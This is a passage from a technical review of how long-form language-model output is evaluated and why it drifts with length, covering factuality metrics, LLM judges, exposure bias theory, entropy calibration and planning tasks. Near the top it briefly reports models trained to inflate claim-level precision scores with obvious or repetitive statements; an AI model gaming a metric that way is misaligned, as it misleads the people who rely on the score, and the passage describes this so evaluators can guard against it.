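| Long | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The long answer scores highest when $K$ is 16, despite its 12 unsupported claims, but the medium answer scores highest when $K$ is 8. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so adding another model to the comparison can change the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower $K$. For a medicine leaflet, the number of unsupported claims is more useful than either version of the score.

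An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, and they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 3%. The evidence did not settle the rest, which VeriScore counts as unsupported along with the contradicted claims.

Claim-by-claim scores are easy to inflate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could reach a precision above 80% while conveying almost nothing. Their remedy is a filter that drops any claim implied by another and gives more weight to informative ones. True but irrelevant claims inflate the scores too, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

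A text can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. In a leaflet, "have a blood test" and "take the first tablet" may both be correct instructions but appear in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model rewrite them with the events in a different order, which changed what seemed to cause what. They measured how often each evaluation method scored a correct summary above a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and the best method they tested, a language model that compared the whole summary with its source, reached 64%.

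### Scores for long documents

Benchmarks for long documents usually use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, with a list of criteria. *WritingBench*, by Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), contains 1,239 writing tasks. For each task, a language model writes five criteria, a smaller critic model scores the text from 1 to 10 on each, and the final score is the average. These scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for scores based on two fixed sets of criteria.

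An average score can hide a serious fault. A leaflet that scores 9 on four criteria and 2 on accuracy still averages 7.6. The critic can also read only 2,048 tokens, while the tested models could write up to 16,000, so it cannot compare page seven of a long leaflet with page two.

Wu and colleagues also used the critic to select training data. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the selected texts scored 8.49, compared with 7.43 for the standard version and 8.16 for ChatGPT-4o. Some of the gain may reflect the critic's preferences, since the same critic selected the data and graded the results.

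*DeepResearch Bench*, by Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), tests systems that search the web and write long reports, using 100 tasks set by experts in 22 fields. For each task, the judge writes weighted criteria for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then scores the report alongside a reference report. The final score is the report's total divided by the sum of both totals, so 50% means equal quality. Du and colleagues introduced the reference because judges gave uniformly high marks to reports they saw alone. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds structured checklists to make the scoring more precise and reproducible.

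A second part of the benchmark checks whether each cited web page supports the statement that cites it. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per task, and 81% of its citations were correct. Perplexity Deep Research averaged 31 supported citations, but 90% of its citations were correct. *AgentDisCo* (2026) leaves this test out because many of the cited pages are no longer online.

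### Measuring concision

A word count shows how long an answer is but not how much of it is padding. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric for padding that needs no reference answer. A language model shortens the answer in three separate ways: it paraphrases the main ideas, selects the most relevant sentences and deletes every unnecessary word. The metric averages the three reductions. If a 60-word answer shrinks to 30, 36 and 42 words, the average reduction is 40%, which suggests a good deal of padding.

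The best version of ConCISE had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE agreed with them 90% to 94% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the researchers had made the wordy answers by telling GPT-4o to add repetition and filler. Ghafari and colleagues also warn that necessary text, such as a legally required disclosure, can look redundant. A dense eight-page reply to a yes-or-no question might also score well. Benchmarks of excess length, such as YapBench, address this fault.

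### How far to trust an LLM judge

Model judges are useful for qualities that no program can test and when there are more outputs than people could read. They tend to work better on narrow tasks. When Ghafari and colleagues asked a model which of two answers was more concise, it agreed with people only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. Having a model shorten the answers and a program count the words worked far better.

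Judges have several well-known biases. They often prefer longer answers, and they may favour whichever answer comes first, which developers can detect by presenting each pair in both orders. *DeepResearch Bench* strips citations from reports before grading because complicated ones can distort the scores. Judges may also favour text from their own model family. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the reference reports came from Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, which also achieved the highest score. The paper reports a strong correlation with human scores, but the ranking would be more convincing if the judge and reference reports came from other companies.

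To check a judge, developers have people label a sample of the same outputs without seeing its decisions. Raw agreement can be misleading. If 2% of leaflets break a rule, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0.

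Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore in this way on 300 claims. It agreed with the consensus of two annotators on 84%, with a kappa of 0.65. The annotators agreed with each other on only 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A developer can therefore have people review only the claims it rejects. Comparing two judges is a weaker test because both may make the same mistake, but disagreement is a useful warning. In *TriQua* (2026), judges from different model families agreed only moderately, and labels for detailed types of error were especially noisy.

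### What a clean test proves

Suppose 300 leaflets pass every check. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 samples, the bound is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out a model that produces nearly 100 bad leaflets in every 10,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 samples without a violation. One violation among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

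The calculation assumes that the checks catch every violation. If a judge misses 30% of them, 300 clean results give a bound of 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Ten leaflets on each of 30 medicines make 300 samples, but if the medicine largely determines whether the model makes a mistake, they provide little more information than 30 independent samples, and the bound is closer to 10%.

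The samples must also be complete outputs, produced by the model with the same prompts and settings as in actual use. Giving the model six correct pages and testing the seventh would repeat the flaw of validation loss. A low violation rate in short texts also doesn't guarantee a low rate in long ones. If each page has an independent 1% chance of a violation, an eight-page leaflet has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one. Later pages may also be worse than earlier ones, a pattern Min and colleagues found even in biographies of only 110 to 150 words.

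They also found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A random sample can easily miss errors that are concentrated in rare cases. Suppose one patient in 200 takes an antibiotic that interacts with milk, and the model gives all of these patients the wrong advice. A test on 300 random patients would miss this error 22% of the time. If all 300 test cases instead come from patients who take the antibiotic, the first answer will reveal the problem.

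## Why does generated text drift as it gets longer?

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) split long answers into statements with known correct values and found that models were more accurate early in an answer than later. This may be because the later statements are harder, but many researchers suspect error accumulation, also called exposure bias, in which one error makes the next more likely.

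Suppose a model is writing page three of the hospital's leaflet and the software draws the name of the wrong medicine, a token with a probability of 1%. The name is now part of the prefix. No demonstration switches medicines halfway through, so training has not prepared the model for this prefix, and its next predictions are less accurate. It may go on to list the wrong medicine's side effects, which makes a return to the right one even less likely. Or it may return to the right name in the next sentence and keep using it. How fast the text drifts depends on how often one error leads to more and how often the model recovers.

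### SFT as behaviour cloning

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem earlier. In imitation learning, a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. Careful drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so a car trained on their driving has few examples of steering back, and a small deviation can grow until the car leaves the road.

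Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular choice of loss. The situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and acting means appending that token to the text. A bound from imitation learning therefore carries over. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token on true prefixes and $E_T$ its total error when it writes $T$ tokens itself. Then

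$$T\epsilon \le E_T \le T^2\epsilon.$$

The lower limit applies if errors have no effect on later tokens, and the upper limit covers the worst case, in which the first error ruins every later token. For example, a model that errs on one token in a thousand makes 0.1 errors on average in a 100-token text if errors don't spread, and produces about 5 bad tokens on average in the worst case. Doubling the length raises these averages to 0.2 and about 19.

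In their experiment with a small GPT-2, the total error grew almost with the square of the length. It was 39% higher than the lower limit under ordinary sampling and 61% higher when the software always took the most likely token. These effects are real but far below the worst case, which would multiply the error several hundred times in continuations of that length. The ideal writer in this comparison was also a small language model, whose probabilities may be unreliable on garbled text.

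### The dispute over exposure bias

Researchers have disagreed about this effect for years. According to Arora and colleagues, in 2019 Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues reported evidence for it, while He and colleagues found that language models could recover from their errors well enough to cancel it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in reliability with length, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is realistic for a wrong dose, which stays in the text, but not for a change of subject that the next sentence reverses.

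In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) objected on different grounds. Teacher forcing follows directly from the chain rule and maximum likelihood, so a model with enough capacity can match the training distribution without ever seeing its own output. Schmidt concluded that exposure bias is poor generalisation, meaning poor performance on text outside the training set, by some measure other than likelihood. On this view, remedies that mix the model's own tokens into its training prefixes work, if at all, as regularisation, which discourages overfitting to the training data. Schmidt also complained that researchers had never separated exposure bias from an ordinary lack of fit, and that their main evidence for a remedy was a slightly better likelihood on test data.

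Arora and colleagues' results partly address this complaint. Switching between sampling and always taking the most likely token changed the excess error substantially, even though it does not affect the model's error on true prefixes. That error therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

More recent experiments directly measure how errors grow. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a small model that handles text and images to match a larger one, then tested it on 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The small model's accumulated divergence from the larger one was greater when it continued its own output than when it continued the reference text, and this difference grew with length.

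*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested a model that generates financial market messages. From 4,096 starting points, it compared the model's continuation with the true one. The two diverged 3.1 times as much in the last 25 of 500 messages as in the first 25, whereas the divergence between sets of real data did not grow. Further next-token training did not slow this growth, but training with a critic, a second network that scored whole sequences, reduced it by 26%. Market messages are not prose, but the result is evidence against the view that a model only needs to fit the data better, unless the model is unable to fit the data.

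*From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced one fact that a model had already stated and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, with no detectable difference between true and false replacements. Later errors therefore depended on which fact the model had stated, but correcting that fact did not explain the drop.

### When length does not matter

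Schmidt's argument assumes that the model can match the training distribution. Two theoretical results show how much depends on that assumption.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study the case in which it holds. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of different models that training can choose from, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the trained model's distribution over whole texts and the demonstrators'. If one of the available models reproduces the demonstrators' distribution exactly, training with the log-loss gives

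$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ does not appear in the formula. Because $D_H$ limits how far the model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can fall below the demonstrators', quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the guaranteed limit on the shortfall at any length. For a real model, however, $\log|\Pi|$ is so large that the formula gives no useful figure.

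Earlier analyses counted wrong predictions instead of using the log-loss, and their bound on the shortfall had an extra factor of the length $T$. If the score is a sum over steps, so that its maximum also grows with $T$, the older bound grows as $T^2$.

The proof is simplest when the expert always writes the same answer to a given prompt. The model's text and the expert's are identical up to the first token where the model departs from the expert, so the chance that the model departs somewhere is the same on the expert's prefixes as on its own. The log-loss bounds this chance for the whole text, and whatever follows the first departure can lower the score by at most its full value. If departures are spread evenly, their rate per token must fall as texts get longer to keep the chance of any departure the same.

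When experts vary their answers, as leaflet writers do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added, but the bound still doesn't explicitly depend on length. This requires that the score's total range stay fixed and that the number of available models not grow with length. The second condition is reasonable for a language model that uses the same parameters at every position.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between model and expert did not grow as the task got longer. In simplified tests on language generation, performance also depended little on length, although these results were less clear.

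### What misspecification changes

A model of limited size cannot reproduce the distribution of all human writing exactly, and a small model cannot exactly match a large one whose answers it learns from. For such misspecified models, Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one available. They define an approximation factor $C$ by

$$D_H^2(\text{trained}) \le C \cdot D_H^2(\text{best}) + \text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows},$$

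where each distance is from the demonstrators' distribution. If $C$ is 1, enough data makes the trained model as good as the best. For the standard log-loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to the length. Ignoring constants, suppose the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001, which guarantees an average score within 0.01 of the demonstrators'. With a factor of 1,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens, the squared distance can be 0.1, and the guarantee weakens to 0.32.

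Log-loss can favor the worse of two models, as an invented example shows. Model A writes ordinary leaflets exactly as the demonstrators do but almost never writes a rare kind that makes up one demonstration in a thousand. On that kind, it gives each token a tenth of the correct probability, which adds 2.3 nats per token to its loss. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, which adds 0.002 nats per token. Averaged over all demonstrations, the added loss is 0.0023 nats per token for A and 0.002 for B, so training favors B.

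This hardly matters for a ten-token answer, where B's total divergence is 0.02 nats. At 4,000 tokens it is 8 nats, which in the worst case is enough for almost every leaflet to break a rule, while 999 in 1,000 of Model A's leaflets would still match the demonstrators'. Training favors B at every length, because both models' losses grow in proportion to length.

Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that changing the loss cannot remove this dependence as long as training still adds up a separate loss for each token. For every such objective, $C$ grows at least in proportion to length in at least one case, even with unlimited data. The proof is limited because it uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike current language models, and because the best model's squared distance in the example is $2^{-T}$, so small that multiplying it by $T$ makes no practical difference. For the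 standard log-loss, however, they also give examples in which the best model's error is large enough for the growth with length to be harmful.

In theory, errors need not accumulate when the model can match the demonstrators, but next-token training protects much less well against accumulating errors when the model cannot. The theory therefore supports each side of the dispute under different conditions. Neither result shows how fast a particular language model will drift.

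### Possible in principle, hard to compute

The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps $C$ constant at any length. It compares candidate models in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole demonstrations, and selects the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. It also replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so a few very improbable demonstrations can't decide the result the way they did for models A and B.

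This is practical for choosing among a few finished models, much like the checkpoint tournament of Chen and colleagues, but not for searching all the parameter settings of a large model. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ constant or close to constant as length grows, even for a simple class of models.

For the same simple models with a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm that learns the text in chunks of $K$ tokens can still lower the factor from about $T$ to $T/K$, but its computing time rises steeply with $K$. The hardness result does not apply if the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities, which developers can sometimes obtain when another model wrote the demonstrations.

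### Entropy calibration

These theorems compare a model with a distribution that nobody can observe directly. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, propose a test that needs only the model and a set of human texts. A model is entropy calibrated if its average loss on its own text equals its average loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

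When a language model is calibrated, the entropy of its output equals its log-loss on human text. If the entropy is higher, the model is less certain while writing than when predicting human text. Calibration does not make a text true or consistent, but entropy that rises steadily is a sign of drift.

The models of 2019 failed this test clearly. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own.

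Braverman and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of this gap. Let $\varepsilon$ be the KL divergence per token and $M$ the size of the vocabulary. After mixing in a share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random text, which prevents extremely small probabilities, the gap between entropy and log-loss per token is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

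The square root comes from a general inequality that limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions, given their total divergence. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the limit is 1.7 nats for a ten-token text. At 1,000 tokens it is 15 nats, which rules nothing out because the entropy per token can't exceed 10.8 nats. Braverman and colleagues show that this worst-case limit can't be tightened in general.

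### Larger models drift at a similar rate

Larger models might drift less because they have lower losses. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, using base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 short stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. The prompts included 128 tokens of human writing, and the continuations were at most 1,024 tokens long.

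The models' loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, but entropy rose as they generated more of their own text. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for prose, but more slowly in larger models for code.

Cao and colleagues summarise the effect of model size with a scaling exponent $b$, where a model ten times larger has $10^b$ times the calibration error. The exponent averaged about −0.05 for prose, so a tenfold increase in size removes only 11% of the error. For code it was about −0.3, so the same increase halves the error.

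Their explanation is that language always contains rare items. In a power-law distribution, the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ means that rare words together make up a large share of the text. Cao and colleagues imagine a simple model that counts the words in $m$ words of training text and generates new ones in proportion to its counts. If it generates a word that it saw only once, it derails and writes with higher entropy from then on. The chance of derailing at each step is proportional to

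$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the exponent is 0, so more data does not reduce the chance of derailing. The added data contains more examples of the old rare words, but it also introduces new ones. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing by more than half. Entropy in this simple model rises in proportion to the number of steps, because generation can derail at any step.

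| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The simple model's predictions are roughly right, considering that it has no grammar or meaning. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare ideas have the same effect in a real model as rare words do in the simple one. But three collections are too few to establish the relationship, and the training data for three of the four model families is not public. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because of changes to their training data, such as a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text.

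*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds that errors compound faster in bigger models, and attributes this to the models conditioning on their own output. This result is more pessimistic than that of Cao and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Cao and colleagues measured uncertainty rather than the number of errors.

### Why current models can still write long texts

Current chat systems regularly write thousands of coherent words despite this tendency to drift. Cao and colleagues argue that they can do so because developers and users lower the entropy of the distribution, rather than sampling from a base model at a temperature of 1.0.

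One way to reduce drift is to change how the software draws tokens. It can use a lower temperature, and it can also use truncation, which removes improbable tokens completely, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. Both reduce the chance of drawing a token that makes the text drift. In the experiments, the temperature that made entropy equal log-loss was similar for small and large models, as one would expect if they drift at similar rates.

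Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually begins with SFT, had a similar effect on most models. It lowered entropy, and went too far in the largest models. Llama 3 was an exception, since its instruction-tuned versions had a larger calibration error than the base models. Cao and colleagues suspect that the software split text into tokens incorrectly for these models. The experiment used finished instruction-tuned models, so it does not separate the effect of SFT from that of any later training.

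Both changes increased the log-loss on human text. Cao and colleagues use this loss to measure diversity, because a model can keep it low only by giving reasonable probability to everything that people write. Losing diversity can affect an answer's content as well as its style. Suppose a necessary warning depends on one token with a probability of 0.5%, and a single alternative has the remaining 99.5%. At a temperature of 0.8, the warning appears in about one leaflet in 750 instead of one in 200. Truncation may remove it altogether. Lower diversity also makes best-of-N sampling less useful, because choosing among ten nearly identical drafts is little better than generating one.

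In excerpts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best text had intermediate entropy. Low-entropy text was repetitive or copied from the training data, and high-entropy text was incoherent. The best setting can also depend on how drift is measured. In tests by Arora and colleagues, GPT-2 had the least excess error at a temperature of 1.2, which increases entropy, because the small model's main fault was repetition.

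### Stability without a loss of diversity

Braverman and colleagues showed that a model can, in principle, be calibrated without increasing its log-loss. Their method raises the probability of each whole text to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. Ordinary temperature does this separately for each token, which generally produces a different distribution over texts. Nobody can compute the whole-text version exactly for a real model because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts.

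Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a prediction. For each candidate token, they estimate the future entropy $F$, the total uncertainty in the rest of the text if the software chooses that token. The adjusted probability is

$$\tilde P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\left\{(1+\alpha_t)\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t F(y_{\le t})\right\},$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets the strength of the adjustment at position $t$ and has nothing to do with the power law. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar term each have a probability of 50%, but the unfamiliar one would add 2 nats of future entropy. Ordinary temperature leaves them equal. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the familiar term rises to 73% and the unfamiliar one falls to 27%. A rare token that leads to no confusion later on avoids this penalty.

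The procedure works backwards from the last position, choosing at each one the $\alpha_t$ that gives the lowest log-loss on human text. It then samples continuations from the adjusted model and trains a predictor of their entropy, to be used at the position before. The log-loss can't get worse, because $\alpha_t = 0$ would leave the model unchanged. Calibration follows because, at the lowest loss, a small change in $\alpha_t$ has no effect on the loss, which is true only when the model's own tokens match human tokens on the adjusted quantity. If the predictors have an average error of at most $\delta$, entropy and log-loss differ by at most about $2\delta$ per token, plus a small term for imperfect choices of $\alpha_t$.

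The proof assumes that such accurate predictors exist and that an efficient algorithm can train them. It also requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. For a 1,000-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 100 million predictors, each with its own sampled training data, so Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical. Braverman and colleagues had already proposed an approximation that requires less computation and looks only one token ahead. In their experiments on an LSTM, an older type of network, calibration lowered the perplexity of the generated text by about 20 points.

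## Can demonstrations teach a model to plan a long document and keep it consistent?

Long-range coherence covers several properties of a whole text. In a coherent medicine leaflet, the drug's name and dose stay the same throughout, and no paragraph needlessly repeats an earlier one. If the first page mentions three exceptions, the leaflet later lists all three. If the second page starts to explain why patients need a blood test, the explanation ends with when to have it.

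A model can keep a name or a dose constant by looking back at what it has already written. Other parts of coherence require looking ahead, such as writing a summary at the top of a leaflet, which depends on everything below it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) studies such lookahead tasks, in which a writer must decide a later token before an earlier one.

A model can fail at these tasks because its errors accumulate and it drifts from a good plan. Software that checks the text and backtracks after an error could still get the planned answer out of such a model. But training may never have taught the model to plan, in which case its first token is already a guess and the software has no plan to recover.

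### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle to test for this second failure. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length lead away from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model must write the path between them.

Suppose the prompt lists the connections 31→8, 5→27, 27→3, 5→12, 3→19 and 12→31, with 5 as the start and 19 as the goal. A person can solve this by working backwards. Only 3 leads to 19, only 27 leads to 3, and 27 is connected to the start, so the answer is 5, 27, 3, 19. With teacher forcing, the model sees the following during training:

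| Next token | True prefix of the answer | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 5 | Trace the path back from 19 |
| 3 | 5, 27 | Find the connection that starts at 27 |
| 19 | 5, 27, 3 | Find the connection that starts at 3 |

Only the first step requires a decision. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct first step when it predicts the later ones, so it can find each of those with a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

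Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can reduce the loss for the whole answer to 0.69 nats by giving 12 and 27 equal probability. All the remaining training signal comes from one token. To predict that token, the model must chain several backward lookups, and the prediction improves only when all of them are right. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

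Two GPT-style models and one with a different architecture, Mamba, trained on 200,000 graphs. They learned to answer the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance, finding the right path about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

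Further tests supported the explanation. When the researchers gave the models a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the training answers gave the path in reverse, even models trained from scratch solved the task, because every step was a simple lookup. Hiding the earlier steps of the answer during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. On most of the others, the models couldn't fit the training data.

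Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. Its author has to invent the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model can learn to write resolutions from the conflict and backstory that come before them. It might then invent a conflict and backstory at random and force a resolution onto them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this.

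### Is the shortcut to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure and proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can in principle solve the task. A model trained to predict only the first step also failed, even though it had no later steps on which to learn a shortcut. The shortcut therefore interferes with learning the first step only indirectly. A model that uses it no longer learns anything useful from the later steps, and the first step alone provides too little information.

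The layout of the prompt also mattered. When the goal came first and the connections of each arm were listed in order, the model solved the task in all 11 training runs, which used two to five arms. When the connections were in random order, the model failed in every run. The ordered layout is much easier because the correct first step is always the same distance before the goal in the list.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, goes further and disputes that the task reveals a basic flaw in next-token training. Several small changes let models learn graphs with shuffled connections using ordinary teacher forcing. One change hid or replaced some of the answer's tokens in the training prefixes. Another named a random node on the correct arm in the prompt instead of the arm's last node, so some examples needed only one or two backward steps.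 Training on graphs of different sizes also helped.

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they break the problem into easier ones that the model can build on to learn the full task. In the original task, every example requires the whole chain of lookups at once. Some changes succeeded even though the shortcut was still available. But all of them became unreliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous, and the largest graphs tested had only five arms of up to 15 nodes. The results refute the claim that teacher forcing can never teach this task, but they don't show that it can teach planning at scale.

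*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which next-token training succeeds. The model memorised the connections of one fixed graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. It could then find paths it had never seen in full, even on very large graphs. Its internal representations reflected the distances between nodes, including nodes that never appeared together in training, so finding a path depended more on those distances than on looking up one connection after another. Writing a leaflet about a new medicine is closer to the original task, because the model has to connect facts that it reads in the prompt.

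Multi-token prediction is another remedy. It trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same prefix, although the model can still generate one token at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data, while those trained to predict one extra token reached 100% after 500,000 examples.

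They then used trees that branch at every step, so that looking up one connection is never enough to find the next node. Ordinary training improved with more data there, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so its advantage must come from more than removing the shortcut. On the logic problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On an arithmetic game, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

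*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several methods that also train a model to predict later tokens made it significantly worse at predicting the next one. The paper proposes training the model to predict its next internal state instead, a method that solved nearly 100% of the path-star graphs tested.

Developers can also reorder the information in the demonstrations without changing the loss. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a future step into the training text as a subgoal, then trains with standard teacher forcing. By generating its own subgoal first, the model could solve a path-finding task on two-armed graphs with paths of length ten. Similarly, a writer's outline puts a document's decisions before the text that depends on them.

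### Do language models plan ahead?

Models trained on ordinary text learn to plan ahead to some extent. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation with the example of a rhyming couplet. An improvising model writes the second line word by word and picks a rhyme only at the end, while a planning model picks the rhyme first and writes a line that leads up to it. The paper cites an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, plans rhymes this way.

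Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

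To test whether the models used the later word, Hanna and Ameisen identified internal features that represented it. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors. When writing couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. These tests involve planning a few words ahead, whereas a leaflet's opening may depend on a section several pages later. The models had also been instruction-tuned, so the results do not show which stage of training taught them to plan.

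### Fine-tuning on long texts

Demonstrations can teach a model to write at length. *LongWriter* (2024) found that models of the time could read 100,000 tokens but struggled to write more than 2,000 words, because their fine-tuning data contained few longer answers. The researchers had an existing model outline long texts and write them section by section. After fine-tuning on 6,000 such texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, models could write more than 10,000 words. GPT-4o graded the results, with coherence as one of several criteria, so the gain in length is better established than any gain in consistency.

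In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 6,000 public-domain books. For each book, language models first summarised the scenes, then the chapters and finally the whole story. The training examples reverse this order, starting with a request for a book and a plan of the whole story, then alternating between detailed chapter plans and the original chapters. Plans make up 39% of the tokens, and the longest training sequences are 262,144 tokens long.

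Training on both books and their plans helps the model much more than training on the books alone would. Because the plans are made from finished books, they can describe the ending before the first chapter begins. The training is still ordinary SFT, with the loss computed on both the plans and the prose.

Zierstek and colleagues tested the model on 360 requests for original stories and fan fiction. They judged writing quality on first chapters only, using seven criteria from narrative theory, such as whether a character's goal stays active. A language model extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether the chapter passed. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven criteria and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on the other three: keeping a goal active, making the initial situation clear and maintaining a consistent viewpoint. These are among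 the criteria closest to coherence, so the overall result is stronger evidence of storytelling ability than of consistency.

A separate test scored each chapter against its plan on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to percentages. The average score was 73.1% for the first chapter, 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last one tested. Part of the early drop occurs because the model plans the first chapter directly from the plan of the whole book and makes the other chapter plans later. But the scores continued to fall, with some variation, as the books went on.

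The model also lost information between the stages of planning. For original stories, the short description of the book matched the user's request with a score of 93.7%. The full plan matched that description at only 54.2%, and the first chapter matched the full plan at 39.2%. The model still directed about half of its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, to material outside the current chapter, so access to the plan was not enough to make the model follow it.

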